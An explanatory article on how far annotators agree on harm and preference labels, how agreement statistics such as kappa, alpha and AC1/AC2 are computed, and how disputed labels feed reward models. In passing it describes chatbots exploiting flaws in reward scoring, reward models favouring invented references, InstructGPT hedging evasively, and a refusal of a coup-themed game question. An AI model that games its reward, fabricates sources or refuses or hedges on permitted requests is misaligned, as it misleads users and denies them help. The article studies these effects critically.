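# How far annotators agree on moral and harm labels in AI datasets, and what that means for reward models

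## How people's judgements of harm become training labels

Companies that run chatbots and comment sections pay people to judge whether text is harmful, then train software on those judgements, which are called labels. An annotator is whoever assigns the label, usually a contractor filling in a web form but sometimes a language model. An item is whatever the annotator judges, which can be a reader's comment, a short description of something a person did, a chatbot's answer or a pair of answers. Annotators disagree a good deal, and researchers who release a dataset usually publish a figure for how far they agreed. To interpret that figure, readers need to know whose labels the researchers compared, what question the annotators answered, and whether anyone removed the disputed items first. They also need to know how labels are processed before a model is trained on them.

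MultiPref is a collection of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with four annotators to each pair. In one item, the user asks what concepts the chatbot would put into a video game whose aim is to overthrow the U.S. government. One answer is a refusal. The other praises the question and discusses politics, sociology and psychology. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this pair among those that split the annotators, who could reasonably prefer either answer. Plenty of games and novels have a coup for a plot, and refusing means treating a hobbyist as a suspect. But if a chatbot will plan an insurrection for anyone who says it is for a game, people planning a real one can use the same excuse.

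Training on a single label slightly raises the model's score for refusing similar requests if the annotator preferred the refusal, and slightly lowers it if the annotator preferred the engaged answer. The label doesn't record the annotator's reason, so nobody can be sure in advance which requests the model will treat as similar. A label favoring refusal could make the model more cautious about coups, about violent games, or about any question containing the word "overthrow".

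### What the annotator records

The simplest label is a yes-or-no answer about a single text. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) asked annotators whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. They had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most, so their agreement figure partly reflects that choice.

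*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Early in the project, annotators marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

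A rating scale lets annotators record differences of degree. InstructGPT's annotators rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a harm scale from 0 to 100 and defined only its ends, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. Annotators used their own values to place prompts in between. Two annotators who would rank every prompt in the same order may therefore score the same prompt 40 and 60, and a statistic that compares the raw numbers will count that as disagreement.

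The third format is a choice between two answers to one prompt, recorded as a preference pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked annotators to try to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. At each turn, the annotators saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and the other became the preferred answer for training. The researchers mostly let the annotators decide what "harmful" meant. Annotators also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the finished data don't show how strong the remaining preferences were.

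Annotators can produce pairs faster by ranking several answers at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

A comparison shows which of two responses an annotator considers less harmful, but not how harmful either one is. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two sets of bomb-making instructions has not approved of either. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by collecting harm ratings as well as comparisons. People and AI models worked together to mark each of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, and graded the unsafe ones as minor, moderate or severe. The team then gathered about 167,000 comparisons.

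### Several labels for one item

When several people judge the same item, dataset builders usually combine their judgements into one training label by majority vote. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten annotators per comment, and if seven out of ten saw an attack, the majority label was "attack". They also tried a soft label, which keeps the shares, in this example 0.7 for attack and 0.3 for no attack.

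A classifier's scores mean different things depending on the labels it was trained on. With soft labels, a score of 0.7 predicts that 70% of annotators would see an attack, while with majority labels it means a 70% chance that most of them would. Soft labels also gave better results. As one would expect, the best classifier's scores tracked the share of annotators who saw an attack more closely when it was trained on soft labels (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.59 with majority labels). Less obviously, it also became slightly better at predicting the majority's verdict, so the margin of the vote evidently holds information that helps predict the majority label.

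When annotators answer yes or no, the average of their answers is the same as a soft label. Civil Comments, a set of about 1.8 million comments from a platform that closed in 2017, uses such labels. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), each comment has at least ten annotators, and its toxicity score is the fraction who marked it toxic. Training does not always use this fraction. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) converts the scores to binary labels with a cutoff of 0.5, so a comment sneering at the idea of reading a book by a woman, which scored 0.83, gets the same label as a comment that half its annotators marked toxic.

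Averaging loses more information on a wider rating scale. If fifty people rate a prompt at 10 and fifty rate it at 90, the mean is 50, the same as if all hundred had rated it 50. A soft label would preserve the split. Researchers can also skip merging the labels altogether. Entrants in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had to predict either the distribution of labels on an item or the label a particular annotator would give it.

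Most reward models are trained without such refinement. Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as standard practice, and they test the alternative of using every annotator's label as a separate training example. Some builders remove disputed items, as NVIDIA did when it prepared HelpSteer2, a set of answers with helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. Often each item has only one label to begin with. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, were labelled by a single contractor each, for reasons of cost. A pair of answers that would have split ten people evenly then looks the same in the training data as a pair on which all ten would have agreed. Any agreement figure for such a dataset has to come from a separate batch of items that several people labelled, and it applies to the rest only if the batch is representative.

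### From preference pairs to a reward

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the layer that chooses the next word with one trained to output a single number, $r$, for the prompt and answer together. Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes the same method.

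Annotators supply choices, though, and the model has to put out scores. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that answer $A$ wins a comparison with answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training then consists of adjusting the model to make the annotators' actual choices probable. For a pair in which the annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

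$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

and the developers minimise its average over all pairs. Readers who know some statistics will recognise logistic regression on differences in reward.

In the video game example, a half-trained reward model might give the engaged answer a score of 1.0 and the refusal 0.2. These scores are invented, but training uses the same arithmetic. The gap is 0.8, so the model's probability that an annotator prefers the engaged answer is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$.

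If the annotator preferred the engaged answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator preferred the refusal, to which the model gave only 0.31, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. The correction is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so a label for the refusal moves the scores more than twice as far as a label for the engaged answer. If training could shift the two scores directly, with a step size of one half, a label for the engaged answer would widen the gap from 0.8 to 1.11 and raise that answer's probability from 0.69 to 0.75. A single label for the refusal would shrink the gap to 0.11 and lower the probability to 0.53, close to even. In reality, training changes the model's weights, so scores for other prompts move too.

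Two features of the formula matter for disputed items. First, it uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no probability. A reward therefore has no natural zero and no point at which an answer becomes acceptable, which is one reason to collect yes-or-no safety labels alongside the pairs, as Ji and colleagues did. Second, the formula assumes that a single reward function explains everybody's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) treats differing preferences among annotators as a violation of that assumption, and cites a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify what the different groups of annotators want. Developers use the formula anyway because it gives a simple loss that works. The effect of a split among annotators on the fitted reward can be calculated, and depends on how the labels reached the model.

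Once trained, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues ran this on roughly half a million prompts, most of which another language model had written. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts far from its starting point, because training for high scores also reinforces answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure as one part of a longer course of training, alongside newer methods that reward answers a program can check. Those newer methods wouldn't work for the video game example, which has no answer key.

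### What the labels are for

Not every dataset of harm labels is used to train a reward model, and low agreement causes different problems in each use. HH-RLHF (the comparisons of Bai and colleagues) and PKU-SafeRLHF are used to train reward models directly. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports experiments on both, so they are still in use. When a reward model is trained on a disputed label, that label becomes part of what the chatbot is optimising for. The people who later talk to the chatbot see only its answers, with no sign that the annotators disagreed about what a good answer looked like.

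The Wikipedia and Civil Comments labels train classifiers, which score comments for a moderator or a website. Low agreement between annotators is less of a problem here because a person can look at the score. A site can set its own threshold or, for example, send every comment scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Google's Perspective API, the best-known tool of this kind, and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Researchers also use classifiers to evaluate other models. Ouyang and colleagues used Perspective to check how toxic InstructGPT's answers were.

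PluriHarms serves mainly as a test. Li and colleagues had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts. They deliberately chose contentious prompts, taking nearly two thirds from the middle of the range of harm they had generated, so low agreement is intended. Disagreement is more of a problem on a test with one "correct" answer per item, because a model that sides with a large minority of annotators is marked wrong, and a score near 100% would mean only that the model had learned to imitate the majority.

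An agreement figure from a toxicity dataset is rather indirect evidence about a reward model. The toxicity annotators answered a different question, in a different format, from the annotators who labelled the reward model's training data, and they were usually different people.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, which is how far a repeat of the labelling would give the same labels. Validity is how far the labels capture what they are supposed to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid, so even a high agreement figure from the right dataset doesn't show that the labels are valid.

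Bai and colleagues told their annotators to reward honest answers but did not expect much fact-checking, and noticed that the annotators often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The same habit could affect a harm label when, for example, someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer advises asking a pharmacist, and the other confidently says yes and links to a medical page that does not exist. If ten annotators all trust the link and choose the second answer, their raw agreement (the share of cases in which two annotators give an item the same label) is 100%, but the label is wrong. Ten more annotators with the same habit would choose the same answer, and a reward model trained on the label will give higher scores to answers with invented references.

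Instructions can have the same effect. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, instead of saying that the pumpkin would explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their own guidelines, which told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. The more closely annotators followed that instruction, the more they would have agreed with each other, and the more strongly the reward model would have learned to score evasive answers above plain ones.

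## Choosing and calculating an agreement statistic

The same labels can give very different agreement figures depending on the formula. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 formulas for unordered categories alone, but readers of harm datasets mostly need five.

### Raw agreement

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments and flag the toxic ones. Each flags 10, including 6 that they both flag. That leaves 4 comments that only the first annotator flagged, 4 that only the second flagged, and 86 that neither flagged. Their labels match on 92 comments, so raw agreement is 92%.

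With more annotators, raw agreement is the share of matching pairs. If $m$ people label an item and $m_k$ of them choose category $k$, agreement on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k m_k(m_k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

and the figure for the dataset is the average over items. Ten annotators who split seven to three over a comment have an agreement of $(42+6)/90$, or 53%, which is low for what most people would call a clear majority. Some researchers instead report how often annotators match the majority label, and for the same comment that figure is 70%. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which of these they are looking at.

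### Subtracting chance

Of the 92 matches, 86 are comments that nobody flagged. Two annotators who flagged ten comments each at random, without reading any of them, would both flag about 1 and both pass about 81, for a raw agreement of 82%. Chance-corrected statistics take this into account with a common formula:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate $p_e$.

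Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own habits. If annotator A gives label $k$ to a share $p_{Ak}$ of the items, and B to a share $p_{Bk}$, then

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

For the 100 comments, chance agreement is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, and kappa is $(0.92-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.56$. Kappa suits two annotators who have labelled the same items with unordered categories. A weighted version counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

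Scott's pi, which is older than Cohen's kappa, pools the two annotators' labels before estimating chance agreement. If $\bar p_k$ is the share of all labels that are $k$, then chance agreement is $p_e = \sum_k \bar p_k^2$. When both annotators flag equally often, pi and kappa are equal.

Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators. It computes $p_o$ as the average of $P_i$ and $p_e$ from the pooled shares. As Gwet (2008) explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, this makes it an extension of Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. It needs the same number of labels on every item, though different people may supply them.

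### Krippendorff's alpha

Crowdsourced data often have gaps, and many harm scales are ordered. Krippendorff's alpha copes with both because it works from disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two labels on the same item. $D_e$ is the average difference between two labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the full expressions:

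$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_k o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck} \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c\sum_k n_c n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

The calculation uses only items with at least two labels. Across those items, $n$ is the total number of labels and $n_c$ is the number with value $c$. The count $o_{ck}$ is the weighted number of ordered pairs of labels on the same item in which the first label has value $c$ and the second has value $k$. Each pair on an item with $m$ labels has weight $1/(m-1)$, so that items with many labels don't dominate the count.

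The researcher chooses the difference $\delta^2_{ck}$ between labels $c$ and $k$ to suit the type of data. For unordered categories, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared distance, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For ordered categories, it depends on how many of the assigned labels fall between the two values.

For two annotators giving yes-or-no labels, the formula for alpha simplifies to $1 - (n-1)\,o_{01}/(n_0 n_1)$. The 100 comments have 200 labels, 20 flags and 180 passes, and the annotators disagree on 8 comments. Alpha is therefore $1 - 199 \times 8/3600$, or 0.558, compared with a kappa of 0.556.

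When two annotators apply unordered labels and none are missing, alpha approaches Scott's pi as the sample grows, as Hayes and Krippendorff explain. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement metrics for language data, mistakenly describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. Pi and kappa differ when one annotator is stricter than the other.

If two annotators each flag 40 of 100 comments and their labels match on 60, kappa and alpha are both 0.17. If a lenient annotator instead flags 20, and a strict one flags those same 20 and another 40, their labels still match on 60 comments. Alpha stays at 0.17 because there are still 80 flags in total, but kappa rises to 0.29 because two people with such different flagging rates would match less often by chance.

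Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a defect in kappa because a systematic difference between annotators makes the labels look more reliable. Cohen designed it this way because he thought a chance baseline should reflect how each person uses the categories. For training data, Hayes and Krippendorff have the better argument. Which annotator labels a comment usually depends on who happens to be available, so a difference in strictness makes the labels inconsistent, and the statistic should count that inconsistency.

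The choice of difference function, $\delta^2$, can matter more than the choice between kappa and alpha. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the categories were treated as ordered but 0.48 when they were treated as unordered, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. To interpret a Krippendorff's alpha reported for a five-point harm scale, readers therefore need to know which difference function the paper used.

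Correlation is a poor substitute on such scales, because it ignores a constant gap between two annotators' scores.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet objects to how kappa, pi and related statistics estimate chance agreement. In his model, an annotator either knows the right label or guesses, picking each of the two categories with equal probability. Only guesses can produce chance agreement. If annotators guessed a lot, close to half of the labels would be flags, so if 90% of the labels are passes, that is evidence that annotators were mostly not guessing.

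He estimates the probability that at least one annotator guessed as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of flags. This equals 1 when flags and passes are equally common and falls towards 0 as either becomes rare. A guess produces a match half the time, so for two categories

$$p_e = 2p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, chance agreement is 0.18, where Cohen's formula gives 0.82. AC1 is $(0.92-0.18)/(1-0.18) = 0.90$.

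AC2 is the version for ordered scales. Each pair of categories gets a weight $w_{kl}$, which is 1 for a match and shrinks with distance, and a near miss earns that fraction of a match in $p_o$. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, gives its chance term for $q$ categories as

$$p_e = \frac{T_w}{q(q-1)}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $T_w$ is the sum of all the weights and $\pi_k$ is the probability that an annotator chooses category $k$. Like alpha, AC2 allows missing labels.

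| Statistic | Labels it suits | Annotators | Source of the chance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Unordered | Two, or an average over pairs | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered, or ordered with weights | The same two on every item | Each annotator's own label shares |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered | Equal number per item | Pooled label shares |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Unordered, ordered or numerical | Any number, gaps allowed | Pooled labels, adjusted for sample size |
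| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Unordered (AC1), ordered (AC2) | Any number, gaps allowed | Estimated amount of guessing |

### Why rare labels lower kappa

Now suppose the two annotators read 100 comments from a forum with far more harmful comments. Each flags 50, and both flag the same 46. They again disagree on 8 comments, so raw agreement is still 92%. But chance agreement is now only $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, and kappa is 0.84 instead of 0.56. AC1 is also 0.84, slightly below its earlier 0.90.

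Both sets have eight disagreements, but these are a larger share of the flags in the first set, where each annotator flags 10 comments, than in the second, where each flags 50. When two annotators flag equally often, kappa also equals $(c-p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of comments each flags and $c$ is the share of one annotator's flags that the other confirms. In the first set $c$ is 60%, and in the second it is 92%.

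Gwet shows how prevalence affects agreement statistics when the annotators' skill stays fixed. In the simplest version of his model, two annotators work independently and are equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. Prevalence then changes kappa but not raw agreement. The table applies his formulas to annotators who are right 95% of the time.

| Truly harmful items | Raw agreement | Flags that a second annotator confirms | Kappa | AC1 |
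|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 91% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 66% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 19% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

Gwet considers the fall in kappa a paradox, and a sign that the chance estimate is wrong when a category is very rare or very common. The annotators perform no worse in the bottom row than in the top one. He also gives a table in which two raters, such as clinicians, sort 125 people by whether they have a trait. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. AC1 for the same data is 0.94, which is closer to what most people would expect from such high agreement.

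His table can also be used to argue against him. One rater put 2 people in the rare category, and the other put 5 different people there. If the rare category were "harmful", the raters would have agreed on no harmful items, and a classifier trained on either rater's labels would learn from flags that the other never agreed with. The bottom row of the simulated table has a similar problem. When 1% of comments are harmful and annotators are right 95% of the time, wrong flags on harmless comments outnumber correct flags by about five to one.

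Krippendorff and Gwet disagree about what "chance" means. Krippendorff considers reliability absent when labels have no relation to the items, whatever the mix of labels, whereas Gwet treats chance as coin tossing. Two annotators who each flag a random 10% of comments and pass the rest would have a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Gwet could answer that people don't guess this way, and he may be right about clinicians, but the assumption is less safe for crowdworkers paid by the comment.

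When harmful items are rare, a low kappa usually indicates a real problem with the harm labels, because the rare flags are what the dataset is for. It does not measure the annotators' skill, since equally careful annotators could get a kappa of 0.4 on randomly sampled comments and 0.7 on comments preselected for nastiness. The simplest remedy, and one that neither side of the dispute has reason to object to, is to publish the share of flags that a second annotator confirms.

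### Preference pairs

Prevalence is much less of a problem for preference pairs. The labels are "first answer" and "second answer", and if the interface shuffles the order, each annotator will choose the first answer about half the time. Chance agreement is then $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

When two annotators each choose between two answers equally often, raw agreement of 70% corresponds to a kappa of 0.40, 80% to 0.60, and 90% to 0.80. AC1, pi and (in a large sample) alpha give the same values, so researchers can use any of them. A mild preference for the first answer has little effect on kappa. If both annotators choose it 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.52, and raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.48 instead of 0.50.

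Converting raw agreement to kappa allows preference data to be compared with toxicity labels. Annotators who match on 78% of preference pairs have a kappa of 0.56, the same as that of the two annotators who matched on 92% of comments and flagged 10 each. A reader who saw only the raw figures would think the preference labels far less reliable.

The shortcut of setting chance agreement at 50% fails if annotators may call a pair a tie, because there are then three categories. It also fails if the data list the preferred answer first, as preference datasets often do. Suppose that any two annotators match on 75% of pairs, and each sides with the majority 85% of the time. If the answers are in shuffled order, their kappa is 0.50. If the majority's choice is always listed first, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.02, even though the annotators' judgements are the same.

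### Two studies of the same harm scale

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept both images and text. They used 726 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and 17 annotators rated the answers on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Across all 2,904 answers, alpha was 0.799. For individual models, it ranged from 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.818 for GPT-4o.

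In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same prompts to four newer models and published alpha and AC2 for all eight models.

| Model rated | Ratings above "not at all harmful" | Alpha, 2025 paper | Alpha, 2026 paper | AC2, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.773 |
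| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.534 | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | – | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | – | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | – | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5 | 27% | – | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Prevalence probably explains only part of Claude Sonnet 3.5's low alpha. Few of its answers were harmful, but GPT-4o had the second-lowest harm rate of the original four models and the highest alpha. By a rough calculation, if the ratings were simply harmful or not, and annotators disagreed equally often about both models, moving from a 19% harm rate to 11% would lower kappa from 0.82 to about 0.71. That is a bit more than a third of the drop to Claude's 0.534.

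Van Doren and Ford attribute the rest to refusals. Annotators marked whether a harmless answer was a flat refusal, and over half of the disagreements about Claude Sonnet 3.5 were between "refusal" and "harmless reply". They explain this by saying that Claude refused more often, but in the 2026 paper 63% of GPT-4o's ratings were refusals, against 13% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's. GPT-4o's refusals may have been easier to recognise.

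Confusion over refusals could lower alpha only if the calculation treated a refusal as a separate level of the scale, and it probably did. Ford and colleagues report that 89% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings were "not at all harmful", counting refusals. If the agreement calculation had also counted refusals that way, at least about 79% of pairs would have matched, but they report exact agreement of 64%. If refusals were a separate level, alpha partly measured whether people agreed on what a refusal is, rather than on how harmful the answer was.

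In the newer figures, AC2 is above 0.92 for both Claude models and GPT-5, even though alpha is below 0.4. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to annotators mostly differing by a single step, which AC2 treats as nearly full agreement. On a five-point scale, Gwet's usual weights count a one-step difference as 0.90 or 0.94 of a match, depending on which version is used.

Partial credit for near misses explains the high AC2 but not the low alpha, since alpha can also give partial credit. Doing so for one-step disagreements raised alpha from 0.48 to 0.76 for the newspaper articles. But the articles' ratings were spread along the scale, while most of the ratings for these three models were at the bottom. Alpha compares the disagreement within items to the spread of ratings across all items, so a one-step difference counts as large when few ratings are more than one step apart.

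Alpha and AC2 can differ widely on the same ratings. In an extreme case, where two annotators each label a random 10% of answers "mildly harmful" and the rest "not at all harmful", alpha is about 0 and AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.99. A high AC2 can therefore mean only that the ratings were never far apart. It doesn't show that annotators could tell a mildly harmful answer from a harmless one, which anyone training a model on those ratings would want to know.

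Clustering is also only part of the explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have about 81% harmless ratings, but their alphas are 0.936 and 0.360. GPT-4o's other ratings are more spread out, and the variance of its ratings is about twice that of Claude's. With squared distances, this difference alone would make Claude's shortfall from an alpha of 1 twice GPT-4o's. It is actually ten times GPT-4o's, so annotators must also have disagreed more about Claude's answers.

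Alpha also changed between the two papers for the models that appear in both. Both papers report 47,408 ratings, but alpha rose from 0.818 to 0.936 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.534 to 0.280 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Neither paper explains why. A change in the difference function or in the treatment of refusals could have caused this.

Alpha also depends on whether answers from different models are pooled. It is 0.799 for the four models together but averages 0.71 when calculated for each model separately. Mixing Claude's mostly harmless answers with Pixtral's mostly harmful ones makes the items easier to tell apart, so the pooled figure overstates how well annotators could rank answers from any one model.

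### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe their agreement figure with a term such as "substantial agreement". These terms come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called kappa slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They offered no evidence for these boundaries. The other common standard is Krippendorff's, from content analysis, the study of texts by systematic labelling. He accepts data with an alpha of at least 0.800, allows tentative conclusions from 0.667, and rejects anything lower.

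The two standards contradict each other, since an alpha of 0.65 is "substantial" by one and unusable by the other. Krippendorff's has a better rationale, because the minimum is supposed to be higher when a mistaken conclusion would be more serious, but the specific values of 0.800 and 0.667 don't follow from the mathematics. As James notes, critics have called fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and proposed comparing an agreement score with the agreement achieved when the labelling is repeated.

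A fixed cut-off for kappa also requires different levels of raw agreement for different kinds of data. To reach a kappa of 0.80, two annotators need to match on 90% of preference pairs. If they are flagging comments, they need to match on 96.4% when each flags 10% of the comments, and on 99.6% when each flags 1%. The label also depends on the statistic. Agreement on the 100 comments is "moderate" by a kappa of 0.56 but "almost perfect" by an AC1 of 0.90. Landis and Koch wrote these labels for kappa, and their scale does not carry over to AC1.

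Hayes and Krippendorff argue that testing whether agreement is better than chance is irrelevant, because labels can easily pass that test and still be too unreliable to use. They recommend estimating the probability that the true alpha is below the minimum the researcher needs. For the newspaper articles, that probability was 1% with a minimum of 0.70 and 95% with a minimum of 0.80.

### What to report with the figure

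According to James, many dataset papers report kappa-type statistics without accounting for label imbalance or sample size. Such a statistic is hard to interpret without five pieces of information.

To interpret an agreement figure, readers first need to know which statistic and categories were used and, for alpha or AC2, which difference function or weights. They also need to know how many annotators labeled each item and whether the figure describes single labels or averages of several, since averages are more reliable. For any kappa or alpha, they need the prevalence too, or preferably the full distribution of ratings if the scale has more than two points.

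A confidence interval shows how much the figure might change with a different sample. For the 100 comments with 10 flags from each annotator, kappa is 0.56, and the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.83. With 50 flags each, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. Rare labels make kappa less certain as well as lower, because the estimate depends on few flagged comments.

Most confidence intervals for agreement statistics account only for the sampling of items. If the annotators represent a larger pool of people, the interval should account for the sampling of annotators too. Gwet calculated both kinds for a small example from Krippendorff, with four annotators and 12 items. Alpha was 0.74, with an interval of 0.42 to 1 for the sampling of items alone and 0.31 to 1 for the sampling of both items and annotators. AC1 and Fleiss's kappa for the same data were 0.78 and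 0.76, so the choice of statistic mattered far less than the size of the sample.

Finally, readers need to know whether anyone removed items before calculating the figure. If a dataset builder removes 4 of the 8 disputed comments, two that only the first annotator flagged and two that only the second did, kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.73. Removing all 8 raises it to 1. A usable report for the original 100 comments might read: "Two annotators labelled every comment in a random sample of 100, and we removed none. Each flagged 10%. Raw agreement was 92% and Cohen's kappa was 0.56 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.83)."

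## Agreement on toxic comments

The *Ex Machina* study of Wikipedia is the usual starting point for research on agreement about online abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues collected more than a million judgements of comments from the site's discussion pages. Two of the three researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Jigsaw later ran contests for toxicity classifiers on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The first contest used Wikipedia comments, and the second used Civil Comments.

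### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Attacks are rare on Wikipedia. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9%, or about 340, were attacks by majority vote of the annotators, which left few examples for a classifier to learn from. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks by majority vote. The combined set has 115,737 comments, and 11.7% of them are attacks.

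The annotators came from a pool of 4,053 people on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower. They first had to pass a ten-question test. More test questions were mixed in with the real ones, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% was removed. This excluded only about the worst 2% of annotators. The researchers also threw out labels where one person had marked the same comment both ways. They don't mention removing comments that annotators disagreed on.

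Alpha for the resulting labels was 0.45, well below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. If individual annotators flagged attacks about as often as the majority did, this alpha implies that two annotators agreed on about 89% of comments, but that the second flagged only about half of the comments the first had flagged.

The choice of comments probably raised this figure, as the choice of wording did. Two thirds of the comments came from blocked users. Attacks are much rarer in the random sample, which would tend to lower alpha there.

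### Comparing a classifier with groups of annotators

An alpha of 0.45 measures agreement between individual labels. Wulczyn and colleagues tested how many annotators their classifier could replace, and their test also shows how much labels improve when several people judge the same comment. They collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments, half from the random sample and half from blocked users. For each comment, they took the majority verdict of ten labels, then drew one to ten of the remaining labels and checked how well these predicted the verdict. They repeated this 25 times with different random splits.

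Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positive items are attacks, and a group's score for a comment is the share of its members who flagged it. A tie counts as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives an AUC of 50 and a perfect ordering gives 100.

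| Who or what predicted the verdict | AUC | Rank correlation with the share of the ten who saw an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 88.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 annotators | 95.5 | 0.65 |
| 5 annotators | 97.1 | 0.68 |
| 10 annotators | 98.5 | 0.71 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 97.2 | 0.66 |

The classifier did about as well as five annotators by AUC and slightly better than three by rank correlation. Wulczyn and colleagues claim that it does as well as three.

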